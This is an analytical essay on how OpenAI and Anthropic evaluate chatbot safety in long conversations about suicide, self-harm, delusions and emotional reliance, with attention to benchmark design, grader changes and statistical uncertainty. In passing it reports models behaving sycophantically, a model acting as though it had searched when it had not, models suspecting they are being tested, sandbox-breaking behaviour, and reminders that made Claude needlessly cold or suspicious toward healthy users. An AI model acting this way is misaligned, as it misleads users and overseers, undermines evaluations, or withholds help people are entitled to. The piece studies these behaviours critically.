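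In the same post, OpenAI reports that the October model scored 91% on a separate set of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the August model. The October model's 95% on the long conversations was higher, but this doesn't show that long conversations are safer, because OpenAI chose the two sets separately and may have graded them by different criteria. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, The Decoder's article on the results, presents the 95% as the updated model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations, without mentioning that it came from a specially built test.

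### Scores from conversations that had already gone wrong

OpenAI published more detailed scores for a set of tests it calls Production Benchmarks. The tests use challenging examples from real use of its products, and a language model grades whether the tested model's output breaks OpenAI's policies. Two categories were new in October 2025. Mental health covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and emotional reliance covers unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT.

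OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (27 October 2025) and *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (12 November 2025) both report scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5. Each score is the share of outputs that did not break the policy.

| Category | August model, October document | October model, October document | August model, November document | October model, November document |
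|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 25.1% | 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 68.8% | 98.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 85.8% | 94.3% |

Both documents show that the August model usually failed the mental health test and the October model rarely did. On emotional reliance, the failure rate reported for the same August model fell from 49.3% in the first document to 31.2% in the second. In the self-harm category that covers intent, the October model cut failures by almost half in the first document but showed no improvement in the second. OpenAI had warned that its two new tests might evolve, and changes in the questions, changes in the grader or random variation in sampling could each explain the shifts. Someone who read only the first document would think the October update did more for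 people who express suicidal intent than someone who read only the second.

The low scores come from tests in which the model continues existing conversations, typically very long ones in which past models had already replied badly. OpenAI describes these conversations in the November document as closer to a "worst case", so the scores do not measure the share of troubled users to whom ChatGPT responded acceptably. For example, a man might have spent an evening explaining that the neighbours are sending him signals, and an older model might have agreed with him several times. The August model's 25.1% means that it wrote an acceptable reply about one time in four when continuing conversations like this. It might have done much better if it had answered the man from his first message.

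The scores also combine the effect of length with the effect of the earlier bad replies. The model might do well in an equally long conversation with good earlier replies. Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail, but this probably has little effect on the scores if the grader checks one new output per conversation, as the description suggests.

Building a test from cases that existing models handled badly also favours any new model over the ones whose mistakes supplied the questions. Suppose two equally good assistants each fail in 100 of 1,000 conversations, but not in the same ones. If a tester builds a test from the first assistant's 100 failures and it fails them all again, it scores 0%. If the second assistant fails a tenth of them, as it does elsewhere, it scores 90%. A test built from the second assistant's failures would give the opposite result. The real effect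 is surely weaker, because models from one company tend to fail on similar conversations.

OpenAI's estimates from real traffic provide a rough check on the benchmark figures in the October document. On the benchmark, unsafe outputs fell by about 90% for mental health (from 72.7% to 7.4%) and 95% for emotional reliance (from 49.3% to 2.4%). In recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that responses that didn't fully comply with its guidelines fell by 65% for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance. The standards differ, since a reply can avoid breaking a policy without fully meeting the guidelines. Even so, the improvement looks real, though smaller than the benchmark alone would suggest.

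Psychiatrists and psychologists also found that the October model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine suit, in challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI published no comparable long-conversation score for GPT-4o in these documents.

The results for GPT-5.1, the next release, are another reason to assess worst-case and ordinary use separately. Its faster version, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored lower than the October model on the mental health benchmark (88.3% against 94.4%), but appeared slightly better when OpenAI tested both on live users, though with low statistical confidence. The slower version, GPT-5.1 Thinking, scored slightly lower than its predecessor on emotional reliance (78.5% against 81.2%), while the live test showed an improvement with high confidence. However, live tests contain so few serious cases that they could easily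 miss a failure that affects a handful of people in very long conversations.

These benchmark scores measure only a model's own output, but ChatGPT also has classifiers between the model and the user. OpenAI had also begun to move sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. That could matter a good deal for the slower models, since GPT-5 Thinking scored only 46.6% on the mental health benchmark in November. Users could be better protected than a model's score suggests, provided that the system recognises in time that the conversation is sensitive.

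### Safety summaries and a gain without a baseline

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI returned to the problem of separate conversations with an update that introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. A model trained to reason about such signs writes the notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. If someone describes a plan on Monday to hurt himself and asks an ordinary-sounding question about medicines on Wednesday, ChatGPT can use the note to interpret the question in the context of the earlier conversation. OpenAI limited the work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and also trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a single conversation.

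The notes can contain mistakes. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A wrong note could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent user as a risk or to overlook a user in danger. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary conversations were broadly as good with the notes as without them, and users had no meaningful preference.

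OpenAI's main results are improvements in "safe-response performance", meaning how often the model gave the intended safe response in conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. In long single conversations, OpenAI reports gains of 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant, it reports gains of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates.

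A 50% gain most naturally means the new rate is one and a half times the old one, and this can describe very different situations.

| Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Unsafe responses per 100, before and after | Fall in unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 70 and 55 | 21% |
| 60% | 90% | 40 and 10 | 75% |

In the first row, the assistant still fails in most of the test conversations after the update. In the second, it fails in one out of ten. Someone deciding whether to let a vulnerable relative use ChatGPT would want to know which row applies, but they can't tell from the reported gain because it is the same in both.

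The figure does set a limit on the starting rate. No rate can exceed 100%, so a rate that rose by half cannot have started above about 67%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the starting rate was at most 50%. On either reading, the earlier system failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The same reasoning puts the starting rate for harm to others at no more than about 86%. (The limit would disappear if OpenAI meant that failures fell by half, but it describes the gain in terms of safe responses.)

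The starting rate of 67% or less and the "over 95%" that OpenAI had reported for long conversations seven months earlier come from different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. In the October chart, the user requests instructions for self-harm, and the model has to keep refusing. In May, the model had to recognize requests that were dangerous because of what the user had said earlier. An assistant that was very good at the first task and poor at the second would refuse an explicit request at turn 150 and still write the page of notes about the cat.

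The gain in May therefore does not show that OpenAI had solved the problem it described in August 2025 or that the October figure was wrong. The baseline, the number of turns and the results at several conversation lengths would allow a much firmer judgement. OpenAI must have had at least the baseline to calculate a percentage gain.

### Break reminders and other limits on duration

Some measures aim to shorten the conversation without changing the model. The August post mentioned that ChatGPT nudges people to take a break during very long sessions, and in October OpenAI listed such gentle reminders among its recent changes. Neither post gives the session length that triggers a reminder or any evidence that people stop when they see one.

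California and New York require companion chatbots to give users periodic reminders. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, to remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York's law requires a notice every three hours that the user is not talking to a person. OpenAI's statement did not prompt either law. By August 2025, New York had already enacted its law and California's legislature was considering its bill.

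A limit in hours is a crude substitute for a limit in turns. Someone who sends a message every minute reaches 180 turns, or about 360 messages counting replies, before the first three-hour reminder. Moore and colleagues found that models failed to discourage self-harm more often with a similar amount of added history, 350 messages. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day for twenty minutes each time spends longer on it in total but may never see a reminder.

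Besides age verification and parental controls, the Raines' suit asks for a stricter safeguard, which is that ChatGPT automatically end any conversation that turns to methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Such a rule would work however long the conversation had run, and it would have prevented the later exchanges in any conversation it caught. But it depends on a classifier recognising the subject, and OpenAI admitted that its own did not always do so. The rule could also cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to at the time. In October, OpenAI published an example of a good reply to a frightened user after many earlier messages, and the assistant in that example encourages the user to keep talking.

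A new chat starts without the assistant's earlier bad replies, which should help if those replies were pulling it off course. But it also starts without the user's earlier warning signs, so someone who was in danger minutes before can look like an ordinary user. Safety summaries could restore the warning signs without the bad replies, though the gains OpenAI reports across separate conversations do not show how often they do this.

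## Anthropic's single-message, multi-turn and continued-conversation tests

In December 2025, Anthropic tested several Claude models on suicide and self-harm using single messages, simulated conversations, and real conversations that had already begun. Its newer models scored only slightly better than an older one on single messages but far better on both kinds of conversation. Because all three tests covered the same subject, their results are easier to compare with one another than OpenAI's scores for long conversations.

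### One subject, three tests

For the single-turn test, Anthropic wrote clearly concerning requests, such as a person in crisis asking for details of methods. It also wrote harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention, and ambiguous ones that might come from a novelist or from someone in distress. The scores below cover only the clearly concerning requests.

In the multi-turn test, Anthropic's policy experts specify a user's character and aims, a Claude model plays that user, and a grader decides whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The third test uses prefilling, in which the tested model takes over a real conversation from an older Claude model.

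| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Simulated multi-turn conversations | Continued real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Gap between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 | 1.4 points | 30 points | 55 points |

In the first column, the two Opus models differ little in how they respond to a distressed person. In the third, Opus 4.1 fails in 64 of 100 conversations and Opus 4.5 in nine.

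The single-message test showed some of the improvement, with failures halving from 2.8 to 1.4 in every 100, but a change that small is easy to overlook when nearly every reply passes. Failures fell by about two-thirds in the simulated conversations and by 86% in the continued ones. If failures in the continued conversations had only halved, Opus 4.5 would still have failed in 32 of 100.

Anthropic first published a score of 70% for Opus 4.5, then corrected it to 91%. It explained in its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 that the lower figure came from an earlier version of Opus 4.5. With the original figure, Opus 4.5 did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on continued conversations, and worse on continued conversations than on simulated ones, but the correction reversed both results. Because two versions of the same model scored 21 points apart on this test, it is important that the score comes from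 the version people actually use.

### Why the three columns are not like for like

The three tests differ in what the model has to do and in how the grader judges it, so Opus 4.1's drop from 97.2% to 56% to 36% does not necessarily mean that the model gets worse as a conversation goes on.

The single-turn test measures whether one reply to an obviously dangerous request was safe. The multi-turn scenarios vary in severity and urgency, and the grader applies more criteria. One poor reply can fail the whole conversation, so the multi-turn score is a rate across conversations rather than individual replies.

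The single-message failure rates can be used to estimate how much of the gap could come from exposure, since each additional reply is another chance to fail. If Opus 4.1 failed independently on 2.8% of replies, its share of clean conversations would fall to 56% after about 20 replies. Opus 4.5, which fails on 1.4%, would reach 86% after about 11. Both models faced the same scenarios, so exposure alone would not explain both scores unless Opus 4.1's conversations were about twice as long.

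The mismatch is larger in the February card, which gives Opus 4.6 a single-message score of 99.75% and a multi-turn score of 82%. The extra chances to fail in a longer conversation could explain that gap only if the conversations had about 79 replies. Anthropic doesn't state the length of its self-harm conversations, but in the excerpts it prints from conversations on other subjects, the user is still trying to get round refusals several turns after the seventh. The lower multi-turn scores must come mostly from harder situations, stricter grading or real degradation.

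The continued conversations are difficult in a different way because they contain past models' mistakes, as OpenAI's worst-case tests do. Anthropic compares the task to steering a ship that is already moving and calls this the harder test.

Opus 4.5, however, did no worse on the continued-conversation test than on the simulated one, scoring 91% against 86%. The five-point difference is within the margin of error, since the February card puts the 86% at plus or minus 10 points. But it is odd that its score did not drop on a test designed to be harder, when Opus 4.1 scored 20 points lower on that test than on the simulated one.

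One possible explanation is that the continued conversation already contains the user's signs of distress, so the model doesn't have to ask questions to uncover them. The model also has to get only one reply right, rather than behave well throughout a simulated conversation. A model that has learned to recognise a bad reply may easily avoid repeating it. Opus 4.1 may also have been at a disadvantage if some of the conversation histories came from it or from closely related models with the same weaknesses.

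None of this isolates the effect of length, because Anthropic reports no scores for the same final messages without the long conversation before them.

### Sycophancy in simulated audits and in continued conversations

The same post contains a larger contradiction between two long tests' results on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy matters most when a user is losing touch with reality.

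Anthropic measures sycophancy and encouragement of delusions partly with an automated behavioural audit. One Claude model, the auditor, plays out a worrying scenario with the tested model over dozens of exchanges. A second model, the judge, then grades the transcript, and people spot-check its grades. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both behaviours. As with OpenAI's gains in safe responses, these figures are relative and come without a starting rate, though Anthropic had already considered Opus 4.1's rate very low.

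Anthropic then had the same three models continue real conversations in which an older Claude model may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model, usually failed to correct course here, even though Anthropic had largely dealt with sycophancy by the audit's measure.

Anthropic thinks the low score of Opus 4.5 probably reflects a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back, found in testing that this could feel excessive, and so reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5.

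The explanation fits the order of the scores, because the model with the most training in pushback corrected course most often. It doesn't explain as well why even Haiku 4.5 failed to correct course in 63% of the conversations, or why Opus 4.5 did so well in the audit despite having less pushback. The two tests may call for different skills. In the audit, the model needs to avoid agreeing too readily from the start, while in the continued conversation it has to contradict something it appears to have said itself, which might be harder for a warm assistant to do gracefully.

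A general tendency to stay consistent with earlier replies can't be the whole cause either, because Opus 4.5 departed from poor replies in 91% of the self-harm conversations. It can change course when the danger is obvious, which it isn't in a flattering exchange about somebody's business plan.

The scores also depend on how many of the conversations needed correcting. Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations and did not select those with inappropriate replies. Suppose 30 of 100 conversations contained real flattery, and the grader gave credit only when the model changed direction. A score of 10% would then mean that Opus 4.5 corrected a third of the conversations that needed it, and the highest sensible score would be 30%. Haiku's 37% would include some unnecessary pushback, which would fit Anthropic's remark that it could feel excessive. If the grader gave credit to every appropriate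 reply, even where nothing had gone wrong, 10% would be a very poor result. Anthropic says the test shows "significant room for improvement", but its post doesn't make clear which reading is right.

Anthropic could test the trade-off directly by training two versions of one model that differ only in how much they push back, then having people rate their warmth and graders rate their honesty on the same conversations. Comparing Haiku and Opus can't do this because they differ in size and in many other ways. A later result suggests that the trade-off is at least not fixed. In a 2026 study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked about relationships. Anthropic had used training data on relationship guidance for Opus 4.7, and the improvement carried over to other subjects. Whether the improvement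 made Opus 4.7 seem less warm to users is a separate question.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model had the best scores of any model so far on the behavioural audit, which by then covered thousands of simulated scenarios and many kinds of misbehaviour besides sycophancy. But such audits are less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Both expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

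### Multi-turn scores from the 2026 system cards

Anthropic has repeated the single-turn and multi-turn tests for its 2026 models. The figures below come from the February card and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July. The first two columns cover the model without a system prompt, the instructions that Claude reads before a conversation starts. Developers who build on Claude's programming interface (API) use the model this way unless they write a system prompt. The last column covers claude.ai, Anthropic's website and app, with its system prompt.

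| Card | Model | Single messages | Multi-turn, no system prompt | Multi-turn, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Sonnet 4.5 | 98.93% | 78% (± 12) | Not given |
| February | Haiku 4.5 | 99.65% | 90% (± 9) | Not given |
| February | Opus 4.5 | 99.56% | 86% (± 10) | Not given |
| February | Opus 4.6 | 99.75% | 82% (± 11) | Not given |
| July | Opus 4.8 | 99.28% | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
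| July | Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| July | Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) | Not on claude.ai |
| July | Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| July | Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |

The single-message scores are all close to 99%, while the multi-turn scores without a system prompt range from 54% to 90%. In July, Mythos 5 had the best single-message score without a system prompt and the worst multi-turn score. If that gap came only from the model having more chances to fail in a longer conversation, its conversations would have needed about 186 replies each.

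Most of the differences between neighbouring models mean little. About 50 conversations would produce an error margin of 11 points around 82%. On that estimate, Opus 4.5 passed 43 conversations and Opus 4.6 passed 41. Anthropic also ran each scenario ten times with variations in the user's manner, so the 50 conversations probably came from only five scenarios. Ten runs of one scenario are less informative than single runs of ten different scenarios, so the true uncertainty is wider than the printed margins. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the four-point difference between their scores is probably noise.

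Less public evidence is available for newer models. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, describes its mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. In multi-turn tests on other subjects, it did better in conversations about biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

In the February card's continued-transcript test, Opus 4.6 scored best, but within the margin of error of Opus 4.5. For suicide and self-harm, the July card reports only single-turn and multi-turn scores, so outsiders no longer see results from the test that most clearly distinguished Opus 4.1 from Opus 4.5.

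### What a changed grader does to a trend

Without a system prompt, the Opus models' multi-turn scores are 86%, 82%, 61% and 69%, in order of release. The February and July figures may not be on the same scale, so the apparent serious decline may not be real.

Opus 4.6's score differs between sources. Its own card gives it 82%, but *Section 8*, part of an outside summary of the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives it only 64%, against 94% for Mythos Preview. According to the summary, updated graders drove the improvement. They check whether the model refers people to crisis services and is clear about the role an AI can play, which were both concerns in the card for Sonnet 4.6.

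Opus 4.6 had not become worse between the two cards, so the tests probably changed, though chance could account for some of the difference. If each score rests on about 50 conversations, an 18-point gap is about two standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 20.

A stricter grader lowers models' scores by different amounts because models fail the new requirements at different rates. If the update only added requirements, every conversation that passes now would have passed before, so Mythos Preview would have scored at least 94% with the old grader. Its lead over Opus 4.6 would then have been between 12 and 18 points before the new requirements widened it to 30. Both gaps are real, but the wider one also reflects how often each model refers people to crisis services, which the old grader may not have required.

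Subtracting a fixed amount also doesn't convert old scores into new ones. Opus 4.6 lost 18 points, but adding 18 points to Mythos Preview's 94% would put its old score at 112%.

The model playing the user also changed. In February, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the simulated user's messages for the conversations that Anthropic printed, and by July, Opus 4.6 wrote them. A more capable model may play a more convincing or more persistent user. According to the July card, scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because of routine updates to the tests. The single-message figures changed too, with Opus 4.5's failure rate on clear-risk messages reported as 1.4% in the December post and 0.44% in the February card.

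If the July grader resembles the one that gave Opus 4.6 its 64%, scores for successive Opus models were flat within the margin of error, at 64%, 61% and 69%. The fall from 94% for Mythos Preview to 54% for Mythos 5 is harder to dismiss. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. The size of the regression is unclear because the July card has no score for Mythos Preview on the newer test.

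Statistical offices face the same problem when they change the basket of goods behind a price index. They price both baskets for one overlapping period so they can join the two series. Anthropic could similarly run one older model on the old and new versions of the test and publish both scores. The July card gives new scores for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alongside those of Opus 5, so comparisons within the card are sound, but trends drawn from one card to the next can't be trusted.

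### Where in the conversation the failures come

A conversation-level rate doesn't show which reply failed, but the cards describe some of the failures, several of which came early. In the February biology tests, Opus 4.6 often gave helpful information in the first few turns before it recognised signs of bad intent. In the July child safety tests, Opus 5 at first accepted an innocent explanation for a request about grooming tactics, then refused once later turns made the user's purpose clearer. In both cases, the model responded more safely as the conversation went on because it had more evidence of the user's intent.

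An excerpt about fake social media accounts shows a different risk. Opus 4.6 repeatedly refused reworded requests, then answered a legitimate question about recruiting people for focus groups. A grader that checks each reply separately would find nothing wrong with that answer. Anthropic also considered it appropriate in itself, but noted that it could add to what the user had already collected.

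On suicide and self-harm, Anthropic's reviewers describe problems that have no obvious connection with conversation length, since any of them could appear in the first reply. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 tended to write long, roundabout replies, and it sometimes speculated about diagnoses or suggested substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute. The July card therefore shows that longer tests find more faults, but it offers little evidence that Claude's safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

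### The system prompt and reminders in long chats

The claude.ai system prompt raised the multi-turn self-harm scores by 21 points for Opus 5 and 38 points for Fable 5. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic added instructions to keep replies concise where appropriate, avoid naming methods, and leave diagnosis to professionals. Gains that large from a few paragraphs of text suggest that the models could avoid many of the failures when instructed to, even in multi-turn conversations.

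Some of the gain for Opus 5 may come from reasoning rather than from the instructions. Its scores without a system prompt average two settings, one in which the model reasons at length before it replies and one in which it doesn't, while on claude.ai it always reasons first. Still, the gains across models are large enough that the instructions probably account for much of the improvement.

The gap matters for people who use Claude through another company's product, because they may be talking to a model without these instructions. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards. On claude.ai, a classifier also looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with helplines, but it is separate from the model and does not affect any of these scores.

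A system prompt comes at the start of a conversation, so its influence might fade as the conversation grows. In 2025, Anthropic inserted reminders into long chats on claude.ai to address this possibility. According to its published system prompt, Claude may forget its instructions over a long conversation, so Anthropic may add a reminder to the end of a user's message. Users complained online that Claude had suddenly turned cold during long conversations, or had started to question their mental health when they were only enthusiastic about a project.

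The complaints resemble Anthropic's finding that Haiku's pushback could feel excessive. A reminder triggered by a chat's length reaches both a novelist on her two-hundredth message and a man who has come to believe that his neighbours are signalling to him. Anthropic could test whether the reminders help by taking long conversations of both kinds and generating the next reply with and without the reminder. It could then count the dangerous replies the reminder prevents in conversations like the man's and the needless interruptions it causes in conversations like the novelist's.

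## OpenAI's simulated users and replayed traffic

In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, one poor reply can fail a whole simulated conversation. OpenAI runs a similar test on mental health but publishes the share of individual replies that were safe, so its higher scores don't show that ChatGPT does better than Claude. OpenAI's 2026 system cards also estimate how often a model will break the company's policies in everyday use. OpenAI makes these estimates by replaying real conversations with a new last reply, and it has compared some of the estimates with what happened after release.

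### A simulated user who reacts to each reply

The simulated-user test covers mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A language model plays a user whom OpenAI describes as realistic but adversarial, and a grader checks every reply from the tested model against OpenAI's policies.

OpenAI's older multi-turn tests used a fixed dialogue and graded only the final reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a simulated user helps find problems that may emerge only in long exchanges.

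The scores below come from that card, dated 23 April, and from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 4 May. Instant models answer quickly, while the others reason longer before answering.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 93.7% |
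| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100.0% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

On self-harm, 6.3% of GPT-5.5's replies were unsafe, compared with 2.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested that change for statistical significance, and it gives no test result for the smaller drop in score between the two Instant models. It describes only one change in the table as not statistically significant, the Instant models' drop on emotional reliance from 99.5% to 96.3%.

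That is a sevenfold rise in unsafe replies, so it is surprising that chance could explain it. If the test had about 190 replies per model, the scores would mean one unsafe reply against seven, which could be luck. With 800 replies, they would mean about 4 against 30, and luck would almost never produce that if each reply failed independently. The mental health test probably had at least 667 replies, because a score of 99.9% requires at least one failure, and one failure among fewer replies would round to 99.8% or less. If the emotional reliance test was about as large, the likeliest explanation is that a few conversations went badly and supplied several unsafe replies each. (This assumes that each score is a simple count of replies.)

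OpenAI also looked at live use of GPT-5.5 Instant and saw no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three subjects. It said it would investigate why its offline tests and online results differed.

### From replies to conversations

The score is a reply-level rate. It is easy to mistake for a conversation-level rate because OpenAI writes that it evaluates "whether any assistant response violates policy".

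OpenAI doesn't give the number of replies per conversation. If each conversation had ten and replies failed independently, GPT-5.5's 93.7% on self-harm would mean that about 52% of conversations contained no violation (0.937^10 ≈ 0.52). Without independence, the share could be anywhere from 37% to 93.7%, depending on how the failures were spread across conversations.

| Model and self-harm score | Clean conversations, failures spread widely | Clean conversations, independent failures | Clean conversations, failures fully clustered |
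|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, 97.7% | 77% | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5, 93.7% | 37% | 52% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, 92.4% | 24% | 45% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, 91.3% | 13% | 40% | 91.3% |

GPT-5.5 scores four points lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI counts individual replies. If failures were independent, the gap would be 27 points when counting whole conversations. The real gap is probably smaller, since failures tend to cluster in the same conversations.

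OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an all-or-nothing score for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its safety rules. A model succeeds against a given number of multi-turn attacks only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI could score its mental health conversations similarly, using grades it already has.

An average over all replies also hides when in a conversation failures occur. In ten-reply conversations, a score of 93.7% could mean that 93.7% of replies were safe at every turn, or that the first five replies were always safe and only 87.4% of the last five were. Such a drop could come from the model becoming less safe over the conversation or from the simulated user pressing harder. OpenAI designed the test to catch problems that appear late, but the published score can't show whether failures are more common in later replies.

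### Why GPT-5.5 scored lower in July than in April

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) repeats the simulated-user test for a new family of models, including the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra. It also gives much lower scores for GPT-5.5 than the April card did.

| Subject | GPT-5.4 Thinking, both cards | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
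| Mental health | 98.5% | 98.1% | 82.0% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.5% | 98.1% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 93.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 94.7% |

OpenAI explains in general terms that comparison scores come from recent versions of its models, and that its policies, graders and test questions change over time. Either GPT-5.5 or the test could have changed. The scores of GPT-5.4 Thinking and two older models are identical in both cards to the last decimal place, so OpenAI probably copied the old figures instead of running those models again.

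Another table in the July card supports the same conclusion. OpenAI merged the hate and harassment categories of its Production Benchmarks, but the older models' scores in the merged category are identical to their earlier scores for hate alone.

If OpenAI also copied the older simulated-user scores, GPT-5.4 Thinking's 97.7% on self-harm and Sol's 85.6% may come from different versions of the test, so nobody can conclude from them that unsafe replies rose sixfold. The July card's comparison between GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models is probably more reliable. Sol wrote far fewer unsafe replies than GPT-5.5 on mental health (0.9% against 18%) and slightly more on self-harm. Terra wrote fewer unsafe replies than Sol on self-harm (5.3% against 14.4%). OpenAI reports no significance tests for these differences.

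The amount of reasoning could also affect the scores. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it runs its safety tests, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most use happens there. The same model could score differently if a test moved from a higher setting to a lower one, though OpenAI doesn't give this as the reason for GPT-5.5's lower scores.

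In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on all three subjects, again counting by reply. Astra also did better on all the sets of conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, as in the example of the notes about the cat. OpenAI also ran these sets with a safeguard that, like its safety summaries, combines warning signs from separate conversations.

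### Replaying recent conversations

Simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so their scores can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI replays real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

OpenAI's researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and have the unreleased model answer each one. Another OpenAI model grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with a given problem is the forecast of how often it will occur in real use. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

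The sample leaves out business accounts, users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that people don't want to keep. Conversations about self-harm in Temporary Chat are therefore missing from both the forecast and the check.

Williams and colleagues sampled user messages, which gives long conversations more weight. In the July card, OpenAI describes sampling conversations at random and regenerating the final reply, so its estimate would mostly reflect short conversations.

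OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would potentially violate its harassment policy before other safeguards, such as classifiers, acted. It expected the real rate to be lower because those safeguards stop some replies. It called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". When it had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite replies in the model's own past conversations, the resulting rates differed from the original ones.

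The July card gives a harassment estimate of 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a sixth of the April estimate for GPT-5.5. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had changed its method so much since April that it could not fairly check the earlier estimates against GPT-5.5's real rates. In its own July comparison, OpenAI estimated that the two models would produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall.

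Only two changes between GPT-5.5 and Sol were significant by OpenAI's test. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed mental health replies fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm in each category and did not adjust for testing about ten categories, so it should expect about one false alarm even if nothing had changed. However, the fall in disallowed mental health replies is consistent with Sol's higher mental health score in the simulated-user test.

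### How well the replays predicted real rates

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the Thinking versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after that model's release but before looking at its real rates. They made the forecasts for the two earlier models in retrospect.

When a problem's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. In the nine categories that the Production Benchmarks also cover, the replays were right in 12 of 13 such cases (92%), while the Production Benchmarks were right in 7 (54%), about the same as chance. Three of the benchmarks' six misses were in extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the benchmarks predicted no change.

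The replays were worse at predicting the actual rates. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated, but assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as using the replays. The replays were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were more accurate in 8. Their largest error was a factor of 21, for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

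The table below shows the forecasts for the three sensitive subjects alongside the change in simulated-user scores from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. The last three columns give unsafe replies per 100,000.

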